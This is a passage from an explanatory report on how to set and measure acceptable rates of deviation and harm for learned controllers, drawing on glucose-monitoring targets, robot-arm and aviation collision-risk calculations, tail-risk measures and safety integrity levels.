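| Below 54 | Under 1% of the time (about 15 minutes a day) | No separate target |
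| Below 70 | Under 4% (about an hour a day) | Under 1% |
| 70 to 180 | Over 70% | Over 50% |
| Above 180 | Under 25% | No separate target |
| Above 250 | Under 5% | Under 10% |

The main targets are still current. A second consensus statement, *Continuous glucose monitoring and metrics for clinical trials* (Battelino, Alexander and colleagues, 2022), repeated both limits on low glucose for most adults. The American Diabetes Association's latest Standards of Care, published in January 2026, keep the goal of less than 4% of time below 70.

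The annual Advanced Technologies & Treatments for Diabetes Congress convened the 2019 panel of doctors, researchers and people with diabetes. Subgroups reviewed the literature, the whole panel voted on their recommendations, and eight professional and patient organisations endorsed the result. Nine companies, including makers of sensors and insulin pumps, gave the congress money for the panel's meeting. Panel members received travel and a night's lodging but no fees, although many had other financial ties to the industry.

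The two cut-offs for low glucose have different meanings. A healthy body starts to release hormones that raise glucose a little below 70, and sensors sometimes show values between 60 and 70 in people without diabetes, so a reading of 69 is a reason to eat something sugary, not an emergency. In a 2017 position statement, the International Hypoglycaemia Study Group recommended that drug trials report readings below 54, which it considers clinically significant with or without symptoms. The group also noted that the glucose level at which symptoms and the hormone response begin can change. Frequent lows reduce it, so the people at greatest risk may get the least warning.

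The percentages have weaker support than the cut-offs. In 2019 Battelino and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had run long-term trials to show how sensor measures predict clinical outcomes. They relied partly on new analyses of an older trial, the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, whose participants had measured their glucose by finger prick seven times on each test day. Each fall of 10 percentage points in time in range was associated with a 64% higher rate of worsening eye disease. Readings below 70 and below 54 were both associated with a higher risk of severe lows. No experiment shows that 4% is a safe limit and 5% is not. The panel based the 4% limit partly on harm and partly on feasibility, including what automated insulin delivery could already achieve for type 1 diabetes.

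Many patients miss these targets. *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring*, a study of children with type 1 diabetes, found that 27% met the 4% target at the start and 42% met it after two years. For the 1% target, the shares were 35% and 46%. Doctors do not take away a child's pump when the child misses a target, so the targets are goals in the clinic. They become acceptance thresholds only if a regulator or a trial protocol makes approval depend on them.

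### When a low reading becomes an event

The percentages do not depend on how the low readings are grouped. One per cent of a fortnight is 3 hours and 22 minutes, so a person could spend three hours of a single night below 54, stay above 70 for the rest of the fortnight, and meet both targets. Another person could reach the same total in a dozen 15-minute dips, which would be much less dangerous than three hours asleep without treatment.

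The 2022 statement therefore defines events as well. A low-glucose event begins when readings stay below 70 for at least 15 consecutive minutes and ends when they stay at 70 or above for at least 15 minutes. The same rule with 54 in place of 70 defines a clinically significant event. If glucose remains below 70 for more than 120 minutes, the event counts as extended, so the single bad night would show up in a report. For extended high glucose, Battelino and colleagues instead require at least 90 minutes above 250 within a moving two-hour window.

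Of the 6,010 dips below 70 in *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia*, 1,368 (23%) lasted only five or ten minutes, so the 15-minute minimum would exclude them. Some of those may have been sensor noise. The requirement for 15 minutes of recovery also merges some dips, so someone whose glucose rises from 65 to 72 for ten minutes and then falls back to 65 has one event, not two.

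There is little evidence that 15 minutes is the right minimum. When researchers planned *Hypo‐METRICS*, a study in several countries, they considered the personal impact of sensor-detected low glucose unclear. They set out to find the glucose threshold and duration that best match what people notice and what affects their quality of life.

Sensors also add uncertainty. They are less precise at low glucose, and sleeping on one can produce a false low by squeezing the tissue around it. Paracetamol makes some models read too high, which can hide a real low. The 2022 statement recommends keeping suspect readings in the analysis of a randomised trial, because such errors should affect both groups about equally. That reasoning doesn't extend to a fixed limit such as 4%, since an error that affects everybody can move a whole group across it.

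The statement also calls for 14 consecutive days of data with at least 70% of the possible readings, and a longer period for people whose glucose varies a lot. The missing readings could add up to more than four days, so the percentages are reliable only if the gaps are unrelated to the person's glucose.

### A neural network that doses insulin

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia tested whether a neural network that delivers insulin automatically could match an established controller, which chooses doses by using a mathematical model to predict glucose. The network implements that controller rather than a dosing method it discovered itself, according to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*.

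Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used the network and the original controller for 20 hours each, in random order. Comparing each person with themselves removes much of the variation between people. The sessions took place in a hotel, where participants kept to their usual routines as closely as they could. UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports time in range of 86% with the network and 87% with the original controller. Time below 70 mg/dL was about 2% with each, within the 4% target. The network needed only a sixth of the computation, which matters for a small pump with a weak processor.

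The results are reasonable evidence that the network copies the original controller well under ordinary conditions, but they provide almost no evidence about rare severe lows. Fifteen people used each system for 20 hours, which totals 300 hours, or 12.5 days. If the network caused one severe low per person per year, which would be a serious defect, there would still be about a 97% chance of seeing none in that time. Even the time in range is a rough figure for any one participant, because each contributed less than a day of data per system and the consensus asks for 14 days.

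Time below 70 mg/dL helps predict severe lows, but Battelino and colleagues stress that no sensor reading can establish that one has happened. A low is severe when the person is so impaired that somebody else has to help, and that depends on the person and the circumstances as well as on glucose. A trial therefore has to record severe lows separately.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review from October 2026, describes a later pilot that lasted longer but had even fewer participants. Pryor and colleagues gave six adults a week with a much smaller network called AIDANET and a week with their usual commercial systems. Users did not tell AIDANET when they ate. Time in range was 67.7%, just short of the 70% goal, and time below 70 mg/dL averaged 1.6%. The standard deviation of time below 70 mg/dL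 was 1.8 percentage points, larger than the average, so exposure to lows differed a lot from person to person. Over the 42 person-days of AIDANET use, the same hypothetical defect would still have an 89% chance of going unseen.

Pryor and colleagues also compared the network's doses with those of the original algorithm on recorded data. In 99% of cases the small automatic doses differed by less than 0.032 units of insulin, and they never differed when glucose was below 70. The agreement below 70 offers only limited reassurance, because insulin works for several hours and the dose that causes a low has usually been given while glucose was still normal or high. The remaining 1% of doses could matter more, depending on how large the differences were and whether they came one after another.

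Commercial systems have far more exposure. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* draws on more than 550,000 days of data from 8,604 users of one closed-loop system. At one severe low per person per year, that many days would contain about 1,500 severe lows, although someone would have to find them in medical records or by asking the users. The University of Virginia's network was still far from commercial use in 2024, when UVA Health said the network needed more research before patients could use it. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved Control-IQ, a separate system that grew out of the same centre's earlier work, for people aged two and over.

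### A rule with three clauses

*Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) combines size and duration in a rule for learned controllers that steer by camera images. The rule applies to TwoRoom, a simulated task in which the controller moves a disk to a goal, sometimes through a doorway. If an action would take the disk into a wall, the simulator cancels the part of the movement that points into the wall, so the disk slides along it. A controller can therefore score a success even if the disk scrapes along walls on its way to the goal.

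To detect this, Deng and colleagues measure how far the disk would overlap the wall along the path that the controller commanded, before the simulator corrects it. They also check for overlap where the disk ends up. With cₜ for the greatest overlap on the commanded path at step t and d(pₜ) for the overlap at the start of the step, the added depth is

δₜ = max(0, cₜ − d(pₜ)).

A run is in violation if it meets any of these conditions:

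- the depth in a single step exceeds 0.501 pixels;
- the added depth over the whole run exceeds 1.001 pixels;
- the disk overlaps the wall for three steps in a row.

The rule allows a thousandth of a pixel for rounding in the simulator, so it also ignores added depths of that size or less.

The invented run below has three groups of contacts. After each step the simulator returns the disk to the wall's surface, so the added depth equals the full depth.

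| Steps | Depth at each step | Added depth in the group | Most steps in a row | Clause the group breaks by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 px | 0.60 px | 1 | Single-step depth |
| 12, 13, 14 | 0.05 px | 0.15 px | 3 | Steps in a row |
| 20, 25, 30, 35 | 0.30 px | 1.20 px | 1 | Accumulated depth |

The contact at step 5 is deep but too brief to exceed the limit on accumulated depth on its own. The gentle scrape from step 12 to step 14 could be repeated many times without exceeding either depth limit. None of the last four contacts is deep or long, but together they total more than a pixel. In the full run, the accumulated depth exceeds the limit at step 20 because the earlier contacts also count towards it (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 1.05).

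The accumulated-depth clause matters only when contacts repeat. A contact that satisfies the other two clauses lasts at most two steps and is no more than about half a pixel deep at each, so its depths add up to at most about one pixel. Apart from rounding, a single contact therefore cannot break the accumulated limit without also breaking another clause. For a single contact, the rule amounts to a simple tolerance curve with one maximum depth and one maximum duration.

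That limit is a fixed total rather than a rate, so it is stricter for longer runs. A controller that touches the wall lightly once every ten steps might pass a 30-step run and fail a 50-step one. TwoRoom stops every run after 50 steps, so the problem is small there, but a robot that works all day would need a limit per hour or per metre travelled. The glucose targets avoid this problem by using percentages of time.

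Deng and colleagues also tested whether the successes flagged by the rule depended on the simulator letting the disk slide along walls. With sliding allowed, an unprotected controller reached the goal in 67.7% of runs, but in only 38.0% without a violation. When the disk instead stopped at its first contact with a wall in each step, the controller reached the goal in 39.0% of runs. This is close to the 38.0% reached without a violation, which suggests that most of the flagged successes depended on sliding. With their own method, which looks for a different action whenever a trained monitor predicts a violation, the disk reached the goal in 54.0% of runs under either setting and never hit a wall on the way.

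Deng and colleagues use a single limit close to zero in the other four tasks. On one called Reacher, a simulated arm violates the rule if it enters a forbidden zone by more than a thousandth of a millimetre, however briefly. In the main tests, the unprotected controller broke the rules in 84.5% of runs on Reacher and 21.5% on TwoRoom. Part of that difference may come from Reacher's stricter limit, so the two rates do not show how much worse the controller is at moving an arm than at moving a disk.

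## Converting deviations into a risk of harm

To turn a rate of deviation into a risk of harm, an operator needs to know how often the machine deviates, how often somebody is in the way when it does, and how bad the harm is likely to be. The disk in TwoRoom can scrape along a wall without hurting anybody, but a real robot that did the same might crush a hand caught between it and the wall.

### From control cycles to harm per hour

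The invented fleet rolls past its limit in 20 of every 10,000 encounters with a stopped school bus. Suppose a child is crossing in front of the car in one of every 100 deviations, and the car hits the child in one of every 50 of those cases. The collision rate is then 0.002 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 4 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, or one in 2.5 million. Multiplying this rate by the average severity of a collision, measured for example in days in hospital, gives the expected harm per encounter. The operator can read the deviation rate from the cars' logs, but the other two probabilities depend heavily on children and streets.

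A learned controller usually acts at fixed intervals, so it is convenient to count control cycles. Let N be the number of cycles per hour, p the probability that a deviation begins in a given cycle, and q the probability that a deviation causes harm. The expected number of harmful deviations per hour is

H = N × p × q.

N × p is the expected number of deviations per hour, and q is the share of them that do harm, so the product of all three, H, is the expected number of harmful deviations per hour. This holds even if the cycles aren't independent, because expected values add either way. When H is small, it is also a close upper bound on the probability of at least one harmful deviation in an hour.

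Suppose a robot's controller runs 250 times a second, which is 900,000 cycles an hour. One deviation in 1,000 causes harm, and the operator's target is at most 10⁻⁶ harmful deviations per hour. The highest permissible value of p is

10⁻⁶ / (900,000 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ deviations per cycle.

The allowance is one deviation per 1,000 hours of operation. If the robot moves to a busier aisle, where one deviation in 100 causes harm, the allowance falls to one per 10,000 hours, even though the controller is the same.

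The probability of a deviation and the probability of harm given a deviation must both be expressed per cycle or both per whole deviation. If each deviation lasts a second, or 250 cycles, the share of cycles spent in deviation is 250 times the probability that a deviation begins in a given cycle. Multiplying that share by the chance of harm per whole deviation overstates the risk by a factor of 250. Multiplying the probability that a deviation begins by the chance of harm per cycle of deviation understates the risk by a similar factor.

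### A robot arm beside a person

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei et al., 2026) applies this kind of calculation to a robot arm that shares its workspace with a person. The learned part of the system predicts the person's movements and does not steer the arm, but the arithmetic is the same. Neural networks use camera images to estimate the positions of 13 of the person's joints and predict them at ten moments over the next 0.4 seconds. The software then draws a sphere around each predicted position. It sets the sphere's size using conformal prediction, a statistical method that calculates the necessary margin from the errors on a separate set of recordings. Each sphere is meant to contain the true position 99.99% of the time.

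Every four milliseconds, a separate program called SARA shield checks whether the arm could take its next step and then stop completely without entering the space that the person might occupy. If not, the arm continues on the last movement that passed the check, which ends in a stop.

Thumm and colleagues define a prediction failure, F, as a prediction in which at least one joint lies outside its sphere at any of the ten moments. A dangerous failure, D, is a contact between the robot and the person after the check has passed. The check rules out contact as long as every joint is inside its sphere, so D can only happen together with F. The rate of dangerous failures per hour is therefore

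PFH_D = N_h × P(F) × P(D | F).

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles per hour, N_h | 900,000 | One check every 4 ms |
| Prediction failures, P(F) | 1.3 × 10⁻² | Recorded human movements |
| Danger given a failure, P(D \| F) | at most about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 dangerous events in 2.65 × 10¹¹ simulated placements |
| Dangerous failures per hour | at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Product of the three |

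P(F) is much higher than the 0.016% error rate of a single sphere in the test, because each prediction contains 130 spheres and fails if any one of them misses. To estimate P(D | F), Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions with the person at random positions and angles around the robot and the arm at a random point in a recorded pick-and-place task. They found four events in 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements, a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The value in the table is about five times higher because it is an upper bound with 99.999% confidence.

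The rate of failed predictions here is about ten million times the deviation rate allowed for the invented robot above, yet the result is just below 10⁻⁶ per hour. It is this low almost entirely because a failed prediction is very unlikely to lead to contact, and that probability comes from a simulation.

The simulated person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. If a worker spent 23 minutes of each hour there and the danger rose in proportion, the bound would be 9.5 × 10⁻⁶. The scene never contained more than one person, and all the test movements came from a single participant in a public dataset. Thumm and colleagues also removed movements faster than two metres a second, the maximum human speed assumed in a safety standard, although a person who stumbles or snatches a hand away can exceed it. They chose the person's position independently of the movement. Real workers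 reach, duck and pull back because the robot is there, so predictions may fail more often close to the arm than far from it.

The bound lies within the range for performance level d (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour), a common requirement for robots that work beside people. Thumm and colleagues describe the bound as "necessary but not sufficient" for that level. The standard also has requirements for hardware and for protection against systematic faults, and their system has no redundant hardware.

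The comparison between methods is more convincing than the absolute figure, because every method ran under the same simulated conditions. With errors modelled as a bell curve and no conformal step, the simulation produced 24,722 dangerous events, and the bound rose to 1.6 × 10⁻² per hour, about 17,000 times higher. A traditional model, in which any part of the body may move at two metres a second in any direction, did better on safety, with a bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. But it reserved 7.6 times as much space around the typical joint, so the robot would have to stop more often.

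### Aircraft at the wrong height

Aviation authorities convert deviations into a risk of harm every year, using records of real flights. The deviations come from flight crews, air traffic controllers and aircraft equipment rather than learned controllers, but the method is a well-developed precedent. Between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet, aircraft cruise at levels 1,000 feet apart. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) defines a large height deviation as a departure of 300 feet or more from the expected level. For each reported deviation, a panel of specialists works out how many minutes the aircraft spent at a wrong level and how many levels it crossed without permission.

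There are two limits, both called target levels of safety. Technical risk, which comes mainly from altimeters and equipment that fail to hold the aircraft's height, may not exceed 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. The total, which also includes operational errors such as a misunderstood instruction, may not exceed 5 × 10⁻⁹. Falk (2017) calculated in *Aircraft ASE and RVSM Collision Risk Analyses* that the total limit equals roughly one fatal accident every 20 years over the continental United States. Over the North Atlantic, where there is less traffic, the same limit equals one about every 83 years, according to the *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025) from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency.

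The collision model treats aircraft as boxes, which collide if they overlap in length, width and height at the same moment. Suppose one aircraft passes another at a relative speed vₓ. If λₓ is the length of an aircraft, the two overlap lengthwise for a time of 2λₓ/vₓ. If pₓ is the probability that they overlap lengthwise at a random moment, they must pass each other pₓvₓ/2λₓ times an hour. A pass becomes a collision if they also overlap in width and height, with probabilities p_y and p_z. Applying the same reasoning to all three directions gives

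collisions per hour = pₓ p_y p_z (vₓ/2λₓ + v_y/2λ_y + v_z/2λ_z).

Traffic counts show how often aircraft are near each other, which determines pₓ. A height deviation changes p_z. NAARMO's *Vertical Safety Monitoring Report for U.S. Caribbean Airspace* (2024), from the agency that monitors height-keeping in North America, puts p_z at 1.93 × 10⁻⁹ for two aircraft on neighbouring levels and 0.42 for two on the same level. An aircraft at the wrong level therefore loses almost all its vertical protection, and the risk grows the longer it stays there.

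The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024) reduces the operational part to a weighted sum:

operational risk = Iₛτₛ + Iₒτₒ + Kₛℓₛ + Kₒℓₒ.

Here τ is the total minutes at wrong levels, ℓ is the number of levels crossed, and the subscripts stand for traffic flying in the same (s) or the opposite (o) direction. The weights I and K give the risk per minute and per level, spread over the year's flight hours. With NAARMO's figures for speed and size, a minute among oncoming aircraft adds about 40 times as much risk as a minute among equally dense traffic going the same way, because oncoming aircraft pass at 960 knots instead of 13. In the Australian version, crossing a level counts as roughly five seconds in the way of other aircraft, the time it takes to climb or descend through twice an aircraft's height.

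The number of deviations affects the sum only through any minutes or levels that each one adds, and many add neither. In NAARMO's records for 2023, March had 19 reports but only three minutes at wrong levels, whereas September had four reports and 31 minutes.

NAARMO's report covers the Miami Oceanic, New York West and San Juan regions. The table compares its results for 2023 with those for the airspace that the Australian agency monitors.

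| 2023 | US Caribbean | Australia and neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deviations | 63 | 65 |
| Minutes at a wrong level | 48 | 48.45 |
| Levels crossed | 33 | 9 |
| Flight hours | 744,216 | 1,182,067 |
| Technical risk (limit 2.5 × 10⁻⁹) | 0.07 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.10 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total risk (limit 5 × 10⁻⁹) | 12.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.51 × 10⁻⁹ |

The two areas had almost the same number of deviations and minutes, but the estimated risk was eight times as high in the Caribbean, where it was more than double the limit. The difference in flight hours accounts for a factor of 1.6. The rest comes from the levels crossed, the density and direction of the surrounding traffic, and any differences in how the agencies set up their models. Equipment contributed very little in either area.

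At 2023 traffic levels, a risk of 12.12 × 10⁻⁹ per hour would mean one fatal accident in the Caribbean airspace about every 110 years. A year without an accident is therefore almost no evidence that the risk is below the limit, and the agencies have to rely on the model.

A single event made up more than a third of the Caribbean total. After a data-entry error in coordinating a flight, the aircraft flew for 31 minutes while the air traffic control system held incorrect information about it. NAARMO attributes 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour to this event. Multiplied by the year's flight hours, that is about a 1 in 300 chance that the error would cause a fatal accident. The model probably overstated the danger, because it assumes typical traffic and traffic was light at the time. NAARMO found no evidence that the aircraft came too close to another. Without the event, the total would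 have been about 7.6 × 10⁻⁹, still above the limit. The total exceeded the limit in every year from 2018 to 2023.

The North Atlantic has the same difficulty. ICAO estimated the region's vertical collision risk for 2025 at 22.0 × 10⁻⁹, and two long events made up 44% of that. Without them the estimate is 12.4 × 10⁻⁹, which is still above the target. The mathematicians who maintain the model are revising it to handle traffic density more accurately and to reduce the influence of such outliers. The first change is easier to defend because using the actual traffic around an aircraft would correct a real error, whereas giving less weight to long deviations simply because they are long would hide the kind of event that leaves an aircraft unprotected for half an hour.

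### Averages and tails

A rate of harm is an average, and two controllers with similar averages can differ greatly in their worst runs. Engineers have borrowed two measures from finance that describe the bad end of the distribution. Let Z measure how bad a run is, with higher values for worse runs, and let β be a level such as 0.8.

- The expected value, E(Z), is the mean cost over all runs.
- The value at risk, VaR_β(Z), is the smallest cost that at least a share β of runs do not exceed.
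- The conditional value at risk, CVaR_β(Z), is the mean cost of the worst 1 − β of runs.

Suppose an operator tests two controllers for the robot arm in ten runs each and records the peak contact force, which should stay below 200 N.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force in each run, sorted (N) | 140, 145, 150, 150, 155, 155, 160, 160, 165, 180 | 80, 85, 90, 90, 95, 100, 100, 110, 240, 360 |
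| Expected value | 156 | 135 |
| VaR at 0.8 | 160 | 110 |
| VaR at 0.9 | 165 | 240 |
| CVaR at 0.8 | 172.5 | 300 |

Controller B is gentler on average and has the lower value at risk at 0.8, because that measure leaves out the worst two runs, the only ones in which either controller broke the limit. The value at risk at 0.9 includes the first of these runs, but it would still be 240 N if the last run had reached 3,000 N. Only the conditional value at risk reflects how bad the worst runs were. An operator should choose the level before seeing the results, since the choice between 0.8 and 0.9 determines which controller looks safer here.

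Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, applied these measures to robustness margins, reversing the sign so that a positive value meant a violation. They tested four neural networks that steered a simulated car through a double left turn, running each 1,000 times with random starting positions and noise in the steering. The car had to stay within 2.25 metres of its planned path.

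The two better networks had full information about the car's state. One learned by imitating a conventional steering controller. The other steered to stay within a safe set of states defined by a learned barrier function. The costs below are upper bounds that hold with 99% confidence.

| Measure | Imitation | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −0.25 m | −0.38 m |
| VaR at 0.85 | −0.17 m | 0.14 m |
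| VaR at 0.95 | 0.46 m | 1.13 m |
| CVaR at 0.85 | 1.44 m | 1.82 m |
| Runs that met the requirement | 97.5% | 86.3% |

The barrier controller was better on average but had a long tail of bad runs, so Lindemann and colleagues preferred the imitation controller. They then found that the tail came from the start of the manoeuvre. From the tenth second onwards, the barrier controller stayed within the limit in all 1,000 runs and had the lowest risk by every measure they reported. An operator who could make sure the car always started close to its path might reasonably choose the barrier controller.

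The figures for conditional value at risk are of little use. Lindemann and colleagues capped the cost of a run at 1.25 metres when calculating them, so the average cannot exceed 1.25 metres, yet both upper estimates do. They acknowledged that the estimates were too loose and dropped the measure from the rest of the comparison. Estimating the average of a tail takes far more data than estimating where the tail begins. The cap also means that a car 1.25 metres over the limit counts the same as one that leaves the road entirely.

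In a follow-up paper, *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) asked whether such results carry over to a different system. They trained six neural networks to drive a small model car along a corridor, using a laser scanner to measure distance to the walls. In the training simulator, with 50,000 runs for each network, value at risk and conditional value at risk at 0.9 were on the safe side for all six. They then repeated the test with two less ideal models of the scanner, one that randomly lost some laser readings and one that had learned from real scanner data. Both measures were now on the unsafe side for all six networks.

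The ranking of the networks also changed, with the lowest value at risk in the training simulator becoming the highest under the scanner model based on real data. In a second experiment, with an underwater vehicle, the networks that did better in a simple simulator also did better in a detailed one, so rankings sometimes carry over.

Cleaveland and colleagues proved that if a system's path never differs from the simulated one by more than Δ, its risk is at most the simulated risk plus Δ. This bound can be too high to be useful. When they used it to bound the value at risk under one imperfect scanner model from results with the other, the bounds were between 2.7 and 3.0, while the measured values were between 0.05 and 0.12. A less strict version that allowed for random differences gave bounds between 0.8 and 2.0.

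Later work turned to conformal prediction, which Lindemann, Cleaveland and two colleagues used in 2023 to plan safe movements in changing surroundings, accepting a 5% probability of failure. Thumm and colleagues point out that this rate is too high for certification. They set a much stricter target of 0.01% for each sphere and included the probability that a failure leads to contact. The earlier work on robustness margins did not address that probability; a car half a metre outside its limit has the same margin whether there is a cyclist or an empty verge on that side.

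### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of a calculation. The matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, and a hazard's cell determines how urgently the organisation must deal with it. A matrix is useful for a first sorting when nobody has good numbers, but the bands can rank hazards in the wrong order.

Suppose a risk matrix defines a hazard as "remote" if it causes between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ injuries per hour and "occasional" if it causes between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². An injury is "serious" if the victim misses between 10 and 100 days of work. A robot that crushes a hand 9 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, with 90 days of work lost each time, is a remote, serious hazard. A robot that bruises a foot 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, with 12 days lost each time, is an occasional, serious hazard, so it ranks higher. Yet the expected loss from crushed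 hands is 0.0081 days of work per hour, more than three times the 0.0024 from bruised feet.

A matrix also rates each hazard separately. A team that lists "robot strikes a person" as one hazard may rate it "occasional", while a team that lists twenty ways it can happen may rate each one "remote", even though the workers face the same risk. With numerical estimates, the second team can add the twenty rates and compare the total with a limit.

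The expected number of injuries is the same for one accident that injures 100 people as for 100 accidents that injure one person each, but an operator, an insurer and the public may not regard them as equally bad. A risk estimate should therefore state the rate and the severity separately, as well as their product.

### When deviations and harm come apart

The number of deviations can rise or fall without a matching change in harm, so report counts alone are an unreliable measure of safety. In the North Atlantic, reported events rose by 38%, from 478 in 2024 to 661 in 2025, while the estimated vertical risk fell by a third. ICAO attributes the increase mainly to a change in how crews receive their route clearances. Mismatches between the flight plan and the clearance contributed to 39% of events, and in 90% of those an air traffic controller stepped in before the aircraft deviated.

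Harm can also happen without any deviation. A push of 150 N is within the robot arm's limit but could knock a frail person over. If r is the probability of harm in a cycle with no deviation, the full rate is approximately

H = N × (p × q + r).

In the invented example, p × q is 1.1 × 10⁻¹² per cycle, which uses up the whole target of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If r is only 10⁻¹², it adds 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and nearly doubles the total. Further training to prevent deviations would not reduce this added risk. The operator would have to lower the force limit, slow the arm down or keep people further away.

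The chance of harm may also be higher during deviations than under average conditions. In the simulation by Thumm and colleagues, the person was in the robot's path about 4% of the time. If a controller's deviations were unrelated to people, somebody would be in the way during roughly 4% of them. But people block cameras, move objects and create situations that were rare in the training data, so their presence may itself cause deviations. In the extreme case, where the controller deviates only when somebody is in its path, the figure is 100%, and an operator who assumed 4% would underestimate the risk by a factor of 26. Operators can avoid this mistake by recording whether anyone was within reach at each deviation.

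## How much risk is acceptable and compared with what

The cars in the invented school-bus example hit a child about once in 2.5 million encounters with a stopped bus. Better data could make that estimate more accurate, but somebody would still have to decide whether the rate is low enough. Depending on the industry, authorities, companies or society make that decision, as Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety*, a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

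People usually defend an acceptance threshold in one of five ways. They may require a system to meet a fixed numerical target, to be as safe as reasonably practicable, to be no worse than what it replaces, or to be better than a competent human. Or they may leave the decision to the people exposed to the risk.

### A fixed number

The argument for a fixed risk limit begins with the idea that everyone deserves the same protection, whatever machine they are near. If people can agree on a risk small enough to impose on others, and engineers can estimate a system's risk well enough, then a system below that limit may enter service. Designers know the limit before they start, and a company replacing a dangerous system must meet the same limit as any other.

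IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four such bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level applies to one safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when somebody opens a gate. The bands below are for functions that run continuously or are needed at least once a year on average.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures in non-stop use |
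|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

For functions that the machine needs less often, the standard limits the probability that they fail when needed. That probability may be as high as one in 10 at SIL 1, but must be below one in 10,000 at SIL 4. Many railway signalling functions meet SIL 4, but some other industries consider it unrealistic.

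These are rates of dangerous failure, not of death, so a risk analysis has to determine which level a function needs. Suppose a dangerous situation arises about once a year, and people will accept an accident once in 200 years. The function may then fail at most one time in 200, a probability of 0.005, which falls within SIL 2.

Each level also has rules for hardware, software development, tools and procedures that become stricter from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Lundteigen explains that the calculated failure rates do not cover every type of failure. This is a serious limitation for learned controllers, whose mistakes are mostly systematic.

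The best-known figure in aviation is stricter than most of these bands. A failure condition that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance from Europe's former Joint Aviation Authorities, explains why. Aircraft systems had caused about 10% of serious accidents, or roughly one per ten million flight hours, and new designs should do no worse. But engineers could not check that total until they had analysed all the aircraft's systems together. The guidance therefore assumes, "arbitrarily", that there are about 100 such failure conditions, which leaves 10⁻⁹ for each.

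The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a different history, in which aircraft systems caused four accidents in ten million hours and the target of less than one was meant as an improvement. In both accounts, the "absolute" number began as a comparison with past accidents and was then divided by a guessed round number.

That makes the number somewhat arbitrary, but it can still be useful, because each design team can work to it without waiting for the others. The guess does matter, though. An aircraft with 300 such failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total risk. (The target levels of safety for aircraft height are a separate matter, since they limit collisions between aircraft.)

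### Dividing a risk budget

A total risk limit is of little use to the engineers who train a controller until they know their share of it. Suppose the developers of a driverless shuttle accept a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. They might divide this limit among hazards, then divide each hazard's share among the parts of the system that could cause it.

| Invented budget | Deaths per hour |
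|---|---|
| **Whole shuttle** | **10 × 10⁻⁸** |
| Collision with another vehicle | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Harm inside the shuttle, such as a fire or a fall | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reserve for hazards that nobody has listed | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| **Collision with a pedestrian** | **4 × 10⁻⁸** |
| caused by sensing and prediction | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| caused by the learned controller | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| caused by brakes and steering | 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
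| caused by remote assistants | 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

If one in 10,000 of the controller's deviations kills a pedestrian, the controller may deviate at most

10⁻⁸ / 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴ times per hour,

or once in 10,000 hours. At ten decisions a second, that is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ deviations per decision. The controller also needs a share of the budget for collisions with vehicles. That share gives another limit on deviations, and the controller has to meet the stricter of the two.

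Failure rates add up when any one failure is enough to cause harm. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, part of a manual for industrial equipment, tells engineers to add the failure rates of all the components in a safety function and compare the sum with the limit. Three components that each have 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour would individually fall within SIL 2, but their combined rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ only meets SIL 1.

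A controller with a fallback can be allowed to deviate dangerously more often, because harm then requires two failures. If a monitor catches 99 of every 100 dangerous deviations, the controller may deviate 100 times as often for the same risk. But the monitor's catch rate has to be measured on the controller's own deviations, because a monitor that learned from the same data may miss the same situations that the controller handles badly. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, accept this kind of calculation only if the system's design gives reason to believe that the failures are sufficiently independent.

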